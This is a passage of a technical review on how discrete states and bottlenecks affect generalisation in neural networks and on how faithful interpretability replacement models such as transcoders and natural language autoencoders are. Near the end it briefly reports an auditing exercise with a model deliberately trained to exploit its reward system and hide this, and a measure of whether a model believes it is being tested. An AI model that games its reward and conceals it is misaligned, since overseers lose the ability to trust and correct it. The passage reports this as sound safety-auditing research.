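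| Depth-first search | 82.0% | 23.1% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | 99.3% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 0% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 96.4% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Independent set | 99.8% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Eccentricity | – | – | 100% | 83.0% |

In breadth-first search, the baseline gets 98.5% of nodes right on the largest graphs but never solves a whole graph, because it still gets about 24 of the 1,600 nodes wrong.

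Newer systems come closer. On four of the tasks, the best competing system for each task got between 95% and 100% of nodes right on graphs of 64 nodes. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova couldn't test the two most recent systems on larger graphs because those systems' code was not public.

The researchers also gave the discrete network a lot of help. Its training data included hints, which give the correct state of every node and edge at each step of the algorithm. During training, the network started each step from the correct states instead of the ones it had predicted, and the researchers always supplied the number of steps to run.

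Hints alone don't explain the result. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report that their network without the discrete layer did no better than the baselines on any task, but they give no figures. The two newest competing systems also learn from hints, and neither was perfect on all four tasks.

Discreteness alone was not enough either. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained models without hints on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. They varied the number of states, the size of the training graphs and the training schedule, but no model was perfect even on validation data. The best models with k states mostly used the states to number nodes by their distance from the start, and they failed on nodes further away than k. More states might have fixed the validation errors, but the rule would still have failed at distances greater than those in training. A correct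 solution needs only two node states and two edge states.

The hints specified which states the network should use, and the discrete layer probably kept it in those states over long runs, just as snapping removes small errors before they build up.

### Networks that merge their own states

A network can also develop discrete states without hints or a bottleneck. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained an ordinary recurrent network with 100 units on the odd-even task, using all strings of up to 10 symbols. Such networks sometimes learn to answer correctly at any length, and theirs was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols.

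To see how this happened, the researchers extracted a state machine from the network throughout training. Each hidden vector counted as a state, so two strings shared a state if they led to the same vector. At first the machine had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, which is little more than a lookup table. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once only a finite machine remained, the error on long strings suddenly disappeared.

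The merging happens because a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden vector. For example, the strings 11 and 101 both contain an even number of 1s. Suppose their hidden vectors are close together, and the network answers correctly after 11 but not after 101. Moving the second vector towards the first also moves the output for 101 towards the right answer, so gradient descent tends to bring the two vectors together. If the strings required different answers after some continuation, merging them would cause an error there, and training would keep them apart.

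Van Rossem and Saxe turn this into a formula for the squared distance between two nearby hidden vectors at the end of training:

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs differ across the continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the hidden vector. The two vectors merge only if B is zero and A is negative. For example, if A = −2 and B = 0, the final squared distance is −1 + 1 = 0. If B is 1 instead, it is 0.41, so the vectors stay separate.

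The condition that B is zero is the Myhill–Nerode test, restricted to continuations in the training data. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and all of the merged pairs agreed on every possible continuation. The formula also implies that merging requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings, so short strings can keep redundant states. Redundant states do no harm as long as the machine is small. The result on pairs of machines in the theory section implies that if a learned machine has up to 10 states and is right on all strings of up to 10 symbols, it is right on strings of any length.

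The theory considers each pair of states separately and assumes a very flexible network, so it may not describe more complicated tasks well. The experiment supports the link between few states and generalisation to longer inputs. It also means a bottleneck isn't necessary for that generalisation, at least on a task this simple.

Lamb and colleagues had earlier tried to encourage this kind of clustering by pulling hidden states towards familiar ones. For the odd-even task, they trained on 256 of the 1,024 strings of length 10 and tested on the other 768. They compared their network with an ordinary one and with one that had the same additional layers but was trained only on the task. Over 100 runs, their network did significantly better than both on the new strings, and on training strings with added noise. The second baseline rules out the extra layers as the explanation, so this comparison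 is better controlled than most. However, the new strings are only mildly unfamiliar, because they are the same length as the training strings.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from having few states. Lamb and colleagues also tested their method on recognising symmetrical strings such as ACAFBBFACA. The network has to remember the first five symbols, each one of eight letters, so it must distinguish 32,768 possible first halves. The method still reduced errors by as much as 70%. Removing noise from the hidden states seems to explain this result better than reducing the number of states.

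### Codes for patches and codes for objects

Whether discrete codes help may depend on what each code describes. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) compares codes for small image patches with codes for object properties. Its model first separates an image into objects, then gives each object several codes, which come to represent properties such as colour and shape. This needs far fewer codes than giving each object a single code. For example, 10 codes can describe all 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes.

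Wu and colleagues tested a classifier on an odd-one-out task. Each image contained four objects, and the classifier had to locate the one with a property that no other object shared. They trained it on objects with 9 shapes and 4 colours and tested it on 3 new shapes and 3 new colours. In a second task, the classifier had to combine the properties of all the objects into a single number, and the new inputs contained familiar properties in new combinations.

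The classifier received either the codes themselves or the codebook vectors they stand for. SysBinder, a continuous model, also separates objects and their properties. These are the accuracies:

| What the classifier received | Odd one out, new shapes and colours | Property task, familiar combinations | Property task, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches: dVAE codes | 26.7% | 27.52% | 19.87% |
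| Patches: dVAE continuous values | 29.5% | 24.51% | 20.51% |
| Patches: VQ-VAE codes | 24.0% | 24.53% | 17.74% |
| Patches: VQ-VAE codebook vectors | 55.6% | 23.73% | 18.80% |
| Objects: SysBinder continuous values | 67.6% | 79.60% | 70.09% |
| Objects: codes | 46.8% | 68.21% | 64.53% |
| Objects: codebook vectors | 99.1% | 75.86% | 71.15% |

Random guessing gives 25% on the odd-one-out task, so the patch codes were useless on new shapes and colours. The paper's text describes both patch models as no better than chance, but VQ-VAE's codebook vectors reached 55.6%.

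The best test of discreteness compares the object codebook vectors with SysBinder, because both represent objects and their properties. The discrete model scored 99.1% on the odd-one-out task, compared with 67.6% for SysBinder, but the two scored almost the same on new combinations in the property task. Wu and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors make it easier to compare properties. Two blue objects can have the same vector for "blue", whereas a continuous model gives them slightly different values, and the classifier may learn to rely on those differences. Sharing a vector would help most when the task is to find a mismatch.

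The classifier did much worse with the codes alone than with their vectors. If codes 17 and 23 stand for similar shades of blue but were missing from its training data, the classifier can detect the similarity only from how close their vectors are. Good generalisation therefore depended on the arrangement of the vectors as well as on having a finite list of them. Someone who reads only the code numbers would miss the similarities that the classifier uses.

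The test objects in the first experiment were also new only to the classifier. Wu and colleagues had trained the image models on all 12 shapes and all 7 colours before freezing them. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can apply existing codes to new cases, but not that a codebook can represent a colour absent from its training data.

### Ten continuous numbers

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested a linear bottleneck whose units can take any value, rather than a set of discrete states. The bottleneck was a small trained layer that received the activations of a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random connections. A linear readout then used the bottleneck's output to predict the next value of a 10-dimensional signal.

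The signals came from systems described by three changing numbers, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Rajpal and Goodman projected the three numbers into 10 dimensions at a random angle and added noise. They trained the network on three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three new systems.

The network fitted the training data without the small layer but failed on both kinds of new input. With the layer, it predicted both well, with about the same error on new systems as on new rotations. Rajpal and Goodman show the losses only in graphs. They conclude that the network needs the bottleneck to generalise in this way.

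Their results on the width of the layer suggest a different explanation. The error fell as the layer grew and was lowest at 10 units, the same as the number of outputs. At that width, networks with and without the layer can compute the same functions, because any linear readout from 500 units to 10 outputs can be rewritten as a 10-unit linear layer followed by a readout that passes those 10 numbers on unchanged. The difference in error must therefore come from how the networks learned their weights.

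Several features of the experiment could explain the small layer's advantage. Rajpal and Goodman trained the layer by backpropagation, with a new random rotation in each batch, so it learned from the same systems in many orientations. They fitted the readout by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the readout had only 10 inputs instead of 500. They also chose the reservoir's settings to minimise error on unseen rotations and used the same settings in all experiments. If they chose them with the small layer in place, the settings may have favoured it.

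Below 10 units, the layer restricts the network, and this made the predictions worse. Each system's state is only three-dimensional, but three units wouldn't be enough because a linear readout from them can only produce signals in one three-dimensional space. Different rotations put the signal in different parts of the 10-dimensional space.

The network also can't continue a signal by feeding its predictions back in as input, so it can't yet simulate a system it has never seen, although it can predict the system's next step.

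### Smaller networks and more varied data

Restricting a layer can make a network worse at its task. Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the hidden layer of their cue-combination network from 200 units to 6. Performance fell considerably as the layer shrank, and the network lost information the task needed about how uncertain its estimates were. In principle, the network could have kept its performance with six units, because four numbers hold everything the task requires.

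Their recurrent networks, which tracked a changing quantity through noisy measurements, were more robust. They still performed well with five units but represented uncertainty no better than a simple baseline that stored recent measurements.

Kalburge and Lengyel varied the width of the cue-combination network but kept the test conditions the same, so this result doesn't directly concern unfamiliar inputs. They tested these separately, with the full 200 units. After training only on weak signals, the network did slightly worse on stronger ones but remained close to optimal. During this training, it gradually discarded information about its inputs and ended up behaving like a model that estimates the quantity well but treats every estimate as equally uncertain.

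More varied training data can help models handle unfamiliar inputs, as advocates expect a bottleneck to do. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to identify the shape, colour, size and material of objects in images. They left some combinations of shape and colour out of the training data and tested the models on those combinations.

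With 8 colours, accuracy on shape dropped by 99 percentage points on the missing combinations, to 1% or less. Random guessing would give 33%, so the network had probably learned to infer shape from colour. For example, if green objects were always cubes in training, it would classify a green cylinder as a cube.

Del Río and colleagues then increased the number of colours to 216 without adding images. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose by 89 percentage points (86 in one figure caption). Training on a quarter of the images with 216 colours gave much better results than training on the full set with 8. Adding images with the same 8 colours made performance slightly worse.

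They considered whether training on more colours helps by acting as a bottleneck. A network trained on 216 colours might lack the capacity to memorise combinations of shape and colour, and so have to learn the two separately. If so, making the network smaller should have a similar effect. But when they reduced the width of the 8-colour network to as few as 32 units, performance fell on both familiar and new combinations. Widening the 216-colour network improved performance on both. Limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit of more colours.

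A better predictor was how much an object's colour revealed about its shape in the training data. The less it revealed, the better the network did on new combinations, with a correlation of −0.79. More colours still helped when this dependence stayed similar, so the dependence is only part of the explanation. Two other changes to the colours gave smaller gains. Randomly shifting the hues improved accuracy on shape by up to 15 points, and limiting each image to three colours improved it by up to 14.8 points, but made colour recognition worse.

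These networks had continuous layers, so the results don't rule out a benefit from codebooks or other discrete states. But they mean that any study of bottlenecks has to hold the variety of the training data fixed.

### Checking the learned states

Most of these studies also looked inside their networks, but in very different ways:

| Study | Constraint or change tested | Other possible explanation or limitation | What the researchers examined |
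|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Discrete states, with hints | No figures for the version without discrete states | Every possible state transition |
| Van Rossem and Saxe | None: states merge in ordinary training | No network with a bottleneck | State machines extracted during training |
| Lamb and colleagues | Pull towards familiar states | Removal of noise, without fewer states | Variety of hidden states |
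| Wu and colleagues | Codes for object properties | Image models trained on all shapes and colours | Codebook on one dataset |
| Rajpal and Goodman | Small linear layer | Training procedure | Match with the true state of the system |
| Kalburge and Lengyel | Fewer hidden units | No unfamiliar inputs in the width test | Whether inputs and probabilities can be recovered |
| Del Río and colleagues | More colours; narrower network | Narrow network may be too weak for the task | Directions that represent shape and colour |

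Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran the most complete check. In their network, a node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and the message depends only on discrete states. With four node states, there are 16 combinations of a node's state and the state of the neighbour that sends its message, however large the graph is. They confirmed that the trained network handles every combination correctly and uses the continuous numbers only to break ties. It is therefore guaranteed to give the right result on graphs of any size if it runs for the correct number of steps. The states were easy to interpret because the hints had specified their meaning in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a bottleneck produces readable states by itself.

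In the odd-even task, Lamb and colleagues measured the entropy of the hidden states, which is lower when a network uses fewer distinct states or uses some much more than others. Their method reduced it from 4.03 to 3.70. Two states would have an entropy of at most 1, so the network was still far from the two-state machine.

Rajpal and Goodman summarised the activity of the small layer in three numbers and compared them with the true state of the system. The match was closest with 10 units, the width that also gave the best predictions. This is good evidence that the layer contains the state, but a correlation doesn't show that the readout uses those three numbers in the way the summary suggests.

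*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, examines how such a layer develops during training. They trained many copies of the network with different reservoir settings and measured two kinds of compression. One is how much information about the settings the three-number summary contains, relative to the reservoir's activity. This fell from 22% to 4%, and half of the drop came in the first 8 passes through the training data.

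The other measure compares how well the summary V predicts its own next value with how well the individual reservoir units X_i predict it:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{i,t}; V_{t+1})

A rise in Ψ means that the summary's future depends less on any single unit. The sum counts information several times if many units share it, so Ψ is negative here and only its changes are meaningful. Ψ fell for about 10 passes and then rose, with half of the rise complete after about 40.

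As a control in the follow-up, Rajpal and Goodman repeated the training with targets in scrambled order or from a different signal, which removed the pattern the network was supposed to learn. The summary's information about the reservoir settings still fell to about 15%, but Ψ never recovered after its initial drop. Much of the first kind of compression therefore happens even when there is no real pattern to learn, and a researcher who measured only this compression could mistake it for evidence that the network had found the structure of the task.

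## Replacement tests in language models

The training experiments used networks that learned small tasks from scratch. To explain an existing large language model, researchers instead use replacement models. They can then test whether the language model still predicts the same words, and whether it responds the same way when they change its internal state.

### Replacing one block

The attention and MLP blocks in each layer of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector that all later layers read. A transcoder replaces an MLP block. For an input x, it computes

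T(x) = W_dec φ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

where φ switches most features off. To train it, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, record what enters and leaves the block, and adjust the transcoder to minimise

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a larger error. After training, the researchers run the language model again with T(x) in place of MLP(x).

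A transcoder makes it easier than a sparse autoencoder to trace how one feature affects another. A sparse autoencoder describes the vectors between blocks but doesn't explain the blocks, so a feature's effect after an MLP block depends on everything else that is active. When a transcoder replaces the block, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight, as long as attention doesn't change. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, readability and faithfulness. However, they measured faithfulness by how much the substitution hurt the language model's predictions, which doesn't test whether the transcoder follows the same steps as the block it replaces.

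In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, points out that a sparse autoencoder only describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder also describes a calculation. A transcoder can have readable features and a low error and still do the calculation differently from the original model. Olah thinks that he and others underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders.

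### Replacing every MLP block

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to all the MLP blocks of a language model at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The vector ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of y^ℓ, the original MLP output. At layer 3, for example, the sum includes features from layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises

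Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

where W_dec,i^ℓ joins all the output vectors of feature i into one long vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

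The free-running replacement model takes all its MLP outputs from the cross-layer transcoder and keeps the original attention blocks. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Replacing each MLP block with a separate transcoder, using the same total number of features, matched less often. Errors add up because earlier replacements distort each layer's inputs, making them unlike the inputs in its training data. If each of the 17 replaced blocks had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, about half of the answers would stay the same (0.96^17 ≈ 0.50).

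The 50% agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted with a confidence of 80% or more. They also left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly. On the remaining tokens, agreeing with the original is the same as being correct, so the test can't show whether the replacement repeats the original's mistakes.

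### An exact match on one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt p and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, and the denominators it uses to rescale vectors. They fix both at the recorded values. They also add an error term to each layer:

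new output = ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ, where e^ℓ = y^ℓ(p) − ŷ^ℓ(p)

On the prompt p, the two copies of ŷ^ℓ cancel and leave y^ℓ(p), so every activation and output is exactly the same as in the original.

The error terms would produce this match for any transcoder, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. Suppose an MLP block doubles its input, and a useless transcoder always returns 0. On a prompt where the input is 3, the block returns 6, so the error term is 6 and the replacement's output is correct. If the input then rises to 4, the block returns 8, but the replacement still returns 6 because the error term stays fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

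An attribution graph built from the local model shows how active features, input tokens and error terms contribute to the output. The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace where their influence comes from. On one prompt that the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with separate transcoders. In another case, the model refused a disguised request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

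Freezing attention patterns leaves part of the computation unexplained even where the error terms are small. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature that marks tokens after "(b)", but nothing showed how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method treats as given.

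### Testing the graph on the original network

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats substitution and causal explanation as different levels of claim about a feature. For the strongest claims, it requires researchers to change the feature and measure how behaviour changes.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature's contribution in turn from the original network and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predictions was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. This is encouraging, but when attention is frozen, the fixed weights almost guarantee that direct effects will match, so only effects that pass through other features are informative. In their case studies, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change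 the output, and they usually reported results from the intervention layer with the largest effect.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement and the original model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably in later layers.

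Making the cross-layer transcoder larger improved its output agreement with the original model, but made the effects of interventions slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause part of the error in size. Even so, a researcher who chose between these transcoders by output agreement alone could pick one that responds less faithfully to interventions.

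### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs because one feature can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With separate transcoders, one path had seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features at layer 1. Merging is harmless if later layers only strengthen the same signal. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

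Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network in which this failure is certain. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer combines the results:

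i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the first-layer values are 1 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph runs straight from the inputs to the answer, bypassing the intermediate values.

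The original and the lookup table respond differently to an intervention. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If someone sets e to 0 between the layers, the original gives i = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The lookup table would still give 1, because its output is already set by then.

Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts. Suppose c and all activations are 1. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, its combined output has length √2 and the penalty is tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89. If two features each write to one layer, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. A shortcut may need more features in total, but once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. An obvious remedy is to penalise the output to each layer separately. A commenter on the paper's forum post tried this on Qwen 3, an open language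 model, and saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

Nobody knows the true circuits in real language models, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and separate transcoders on GPT-2 small under closely matched conditions. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, features from the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs. With separate transcoders, the contributions were spread roughly evenly across layers. These results fit the theory, but harmless merging of repeated signals would also move features to earlier layers. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups,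 so other differences between them may have affected the results.

For Gemma's recitation of the MIT software licence, the separate transcoders contained some abstract features that were active on varied prompts and changed the model's output when the researchers manipulated them. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features. Another commenter objected that this might be a single missed feature, and Lange and colleagues replied that they were working on more cases.

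The discussion under the post also covered whether collapsed steps matter if the outputs are right. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test but rejected this definition of unfaithfulness, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answers for all numbers and still be different methods. The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast outputs, but too weak for someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, or who plans to edit the intermediate step.

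### A memorised example the original never memorised

Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah demonstrated this with a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. An exact solution needs two simple features per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Transcoders trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that detected p and produced the whole output for it, although the original layer processes p like any other input. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature can replace three. Such features appeared only when the data contained repeats and training encouraged sparsity.

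The extra feature gives the right output at p but the wrong output at nearby points. Suppose it adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), as the original does. If the first input falls to 0.5, the original gives (0.5, 1, 1) because it handles the three numbers independently, but the feature lowers all three outputs and gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

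Internet text contains many repeated passages, so a transcoder could learn to recognise passages that the language model processes like any other text. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the language model had memorised them. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians as well as outputs. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are:

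| | Original layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs are identical, but six entries differ by 1. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²_F

Here the penalty would be 6. Computing full tables for a large model would take far too much compute, so Olah estimates the penalty by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. In his toy problem, adding the penalty removed the memorising feature but slightly distorted some of the remaining features.

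The same comparison would detect the collapsed circuit. In the original network, when both pairs differ, raising e by a small amount raises i by the same amount. In the lookup table, the corresponding derivative is zero because no second-layer feature is active.

A transcoder can match the original network's Jacobian spuriously by adding features that are barely active but have large weights. These features change the derivatives but barely reduce sparsity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, each neuron serves several features, and this sharing adds small side effects to the derivatives. A transcoder that copied all of them would be harder to interpret.

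### Transcoders compared with the original neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used Jacobians to evaluate existing transcoders rather than to train new ones. It compared the transcoders with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the original MLP block's most active neurons, typically around 50 or 64, and sets the rest to zero. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of this reduced block matched the full block's at least as well as the transcoder's did. At layer 22, the transcoder's similarity to the original was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

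The advantage comes partly from how the reduced block is built. The Jacobian of an MLP block is a sum with one term for each neuron, and the reduced block keeps some of those terms unchanged, while a transcoder has to learn its own terms. But keeping the original terms is also the argument for using neurons, because each remaining unit certainly exists in the original network.

Other measures gave mixed results:

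| Test | Transcoders | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Lower | Higher |
| KL divergence from the original's predictions, after correction | Higher | Lower |
| Best unit's strongest example contains the target two-word phrase | 75.6% of phrases | Close to 0% |
| Readability of strongest activations | Similar | Similar |
| Readability across the full range of activations | Better | Worse |

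The correction in the second row is a linear map that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on the output of the reduced block. Without it, the neurons did badly on the first two measures. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas standard transcoder training targets reconstruction. Still, this is another case where lower reconstruction error did not mean better predictions.

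Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features were near-copies of single neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched one neuron's. Neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers. Alone, they matched the original Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

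The remaining features also depended more on chance. When the researchers trained two transcoders with 32,000 features from different random starting points, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. In one common type of transcoder, many of the others stayed close to their random starting directions. This makes good readability scores less reassuring, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

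Neuron features also had strong causal effects in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the contributions of the features that matched known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the original networks use the other features. A feature for the colour red, for instance, combined several neurons that each also responded to unrelated things, and it seemed easier to read than those neurons. Their Jacobian tests only measure responses to very small changes, so larger interventions could give a different ranking. They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This is consistent with the collapsed-circuit argument but doesn't establish it.

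### Text as a bottleneck

A natural language autoencoder describes a language model's activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld give a detailed account of it. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word and writes a description of four or five short fragments. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Both are trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

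This objective does not require readable English. The two copies could develop a code that people can't read, or the verbaliser could quote the input text. To keep the descriptions readable, the Anthropic team first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. For three Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, the reconstructions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance at a single layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network.

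Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Consider the description "responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half would leave the score unchanged, and a description with a false second half would also score well if its wording pointed to a similar activation. The score therefore measures whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

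An experiment by the Anthropic team partly supports this. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by deleting false claims on a related subject and then false claims on an unrelated one. The gap between the two kinds of false claim suggests that a claim's subject affects the reconstruction, as well as its truth. However, the trends were noisy, and the team didn't test claims about the model's own reasoning. Training didn't reduce the rate of invented details.

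Defenders can reply that a description or graph only has to supply a hypothesis, which researchers can then check on the original network. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder showed a "Texas" feature leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with a "California" feature in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". A badly wrong hypothesis would probably have failed this test, because the answer came from the original model. In a similar test of a natural language autoencoder, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme. They then added the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions to the original model, which ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

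Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks are much stronger than reconstruction, but they see two limits. The features that researchers manipulate still come from the replacement, and a successful edit shows that a state affects the output but does not establish what the state represents. For example, the Anthropic team used descriptions to measure whether a model believes that it is being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction when they made prompts more realistic. It would have moved the same way if the underlying state tracked how artificial a prompt looks. Testing prompts that look artificial but come from real users could help to distinguish these two explanations.

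The lack of ground truth is most serious for hidden objectives, which are among the main things safety researchers hope to find. In one exercise, the Anthropic team studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which auditors with sparse autoencoders had not managed. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's descriptions can suggest useful hypotheses. The auditor's success could be verified because the researchers had planted the objective.

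### Sparse weights and bridges

Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a network from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published a version for transformers in which training forces most weights to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a person can follow the connections involved in a simple task. This method limits the connections between units, whereas a transcoder limits how many features are active. The readable network is also the one that produces the answers, so there is no replacement error. However, a sparse network is less capable than a dense one of the same size.

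The OpenAI team applied the method to an existing dense model by training bridges, maps that translate activations between the dense model and a sparse one at each layer. A researcher can change a unit in the sparse model, translate the change across the bridge and see whether the dense model's output changes as expected. The sparse model then has the same role as a transcoder, so its faithfulness to the dense model also needs testing. A successful edit would show that the translated state affects the dense model's output, but the dense model could still reach that state by different steps from the sparse model's.

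## Shift tests: do simplified models still match the original on new data?

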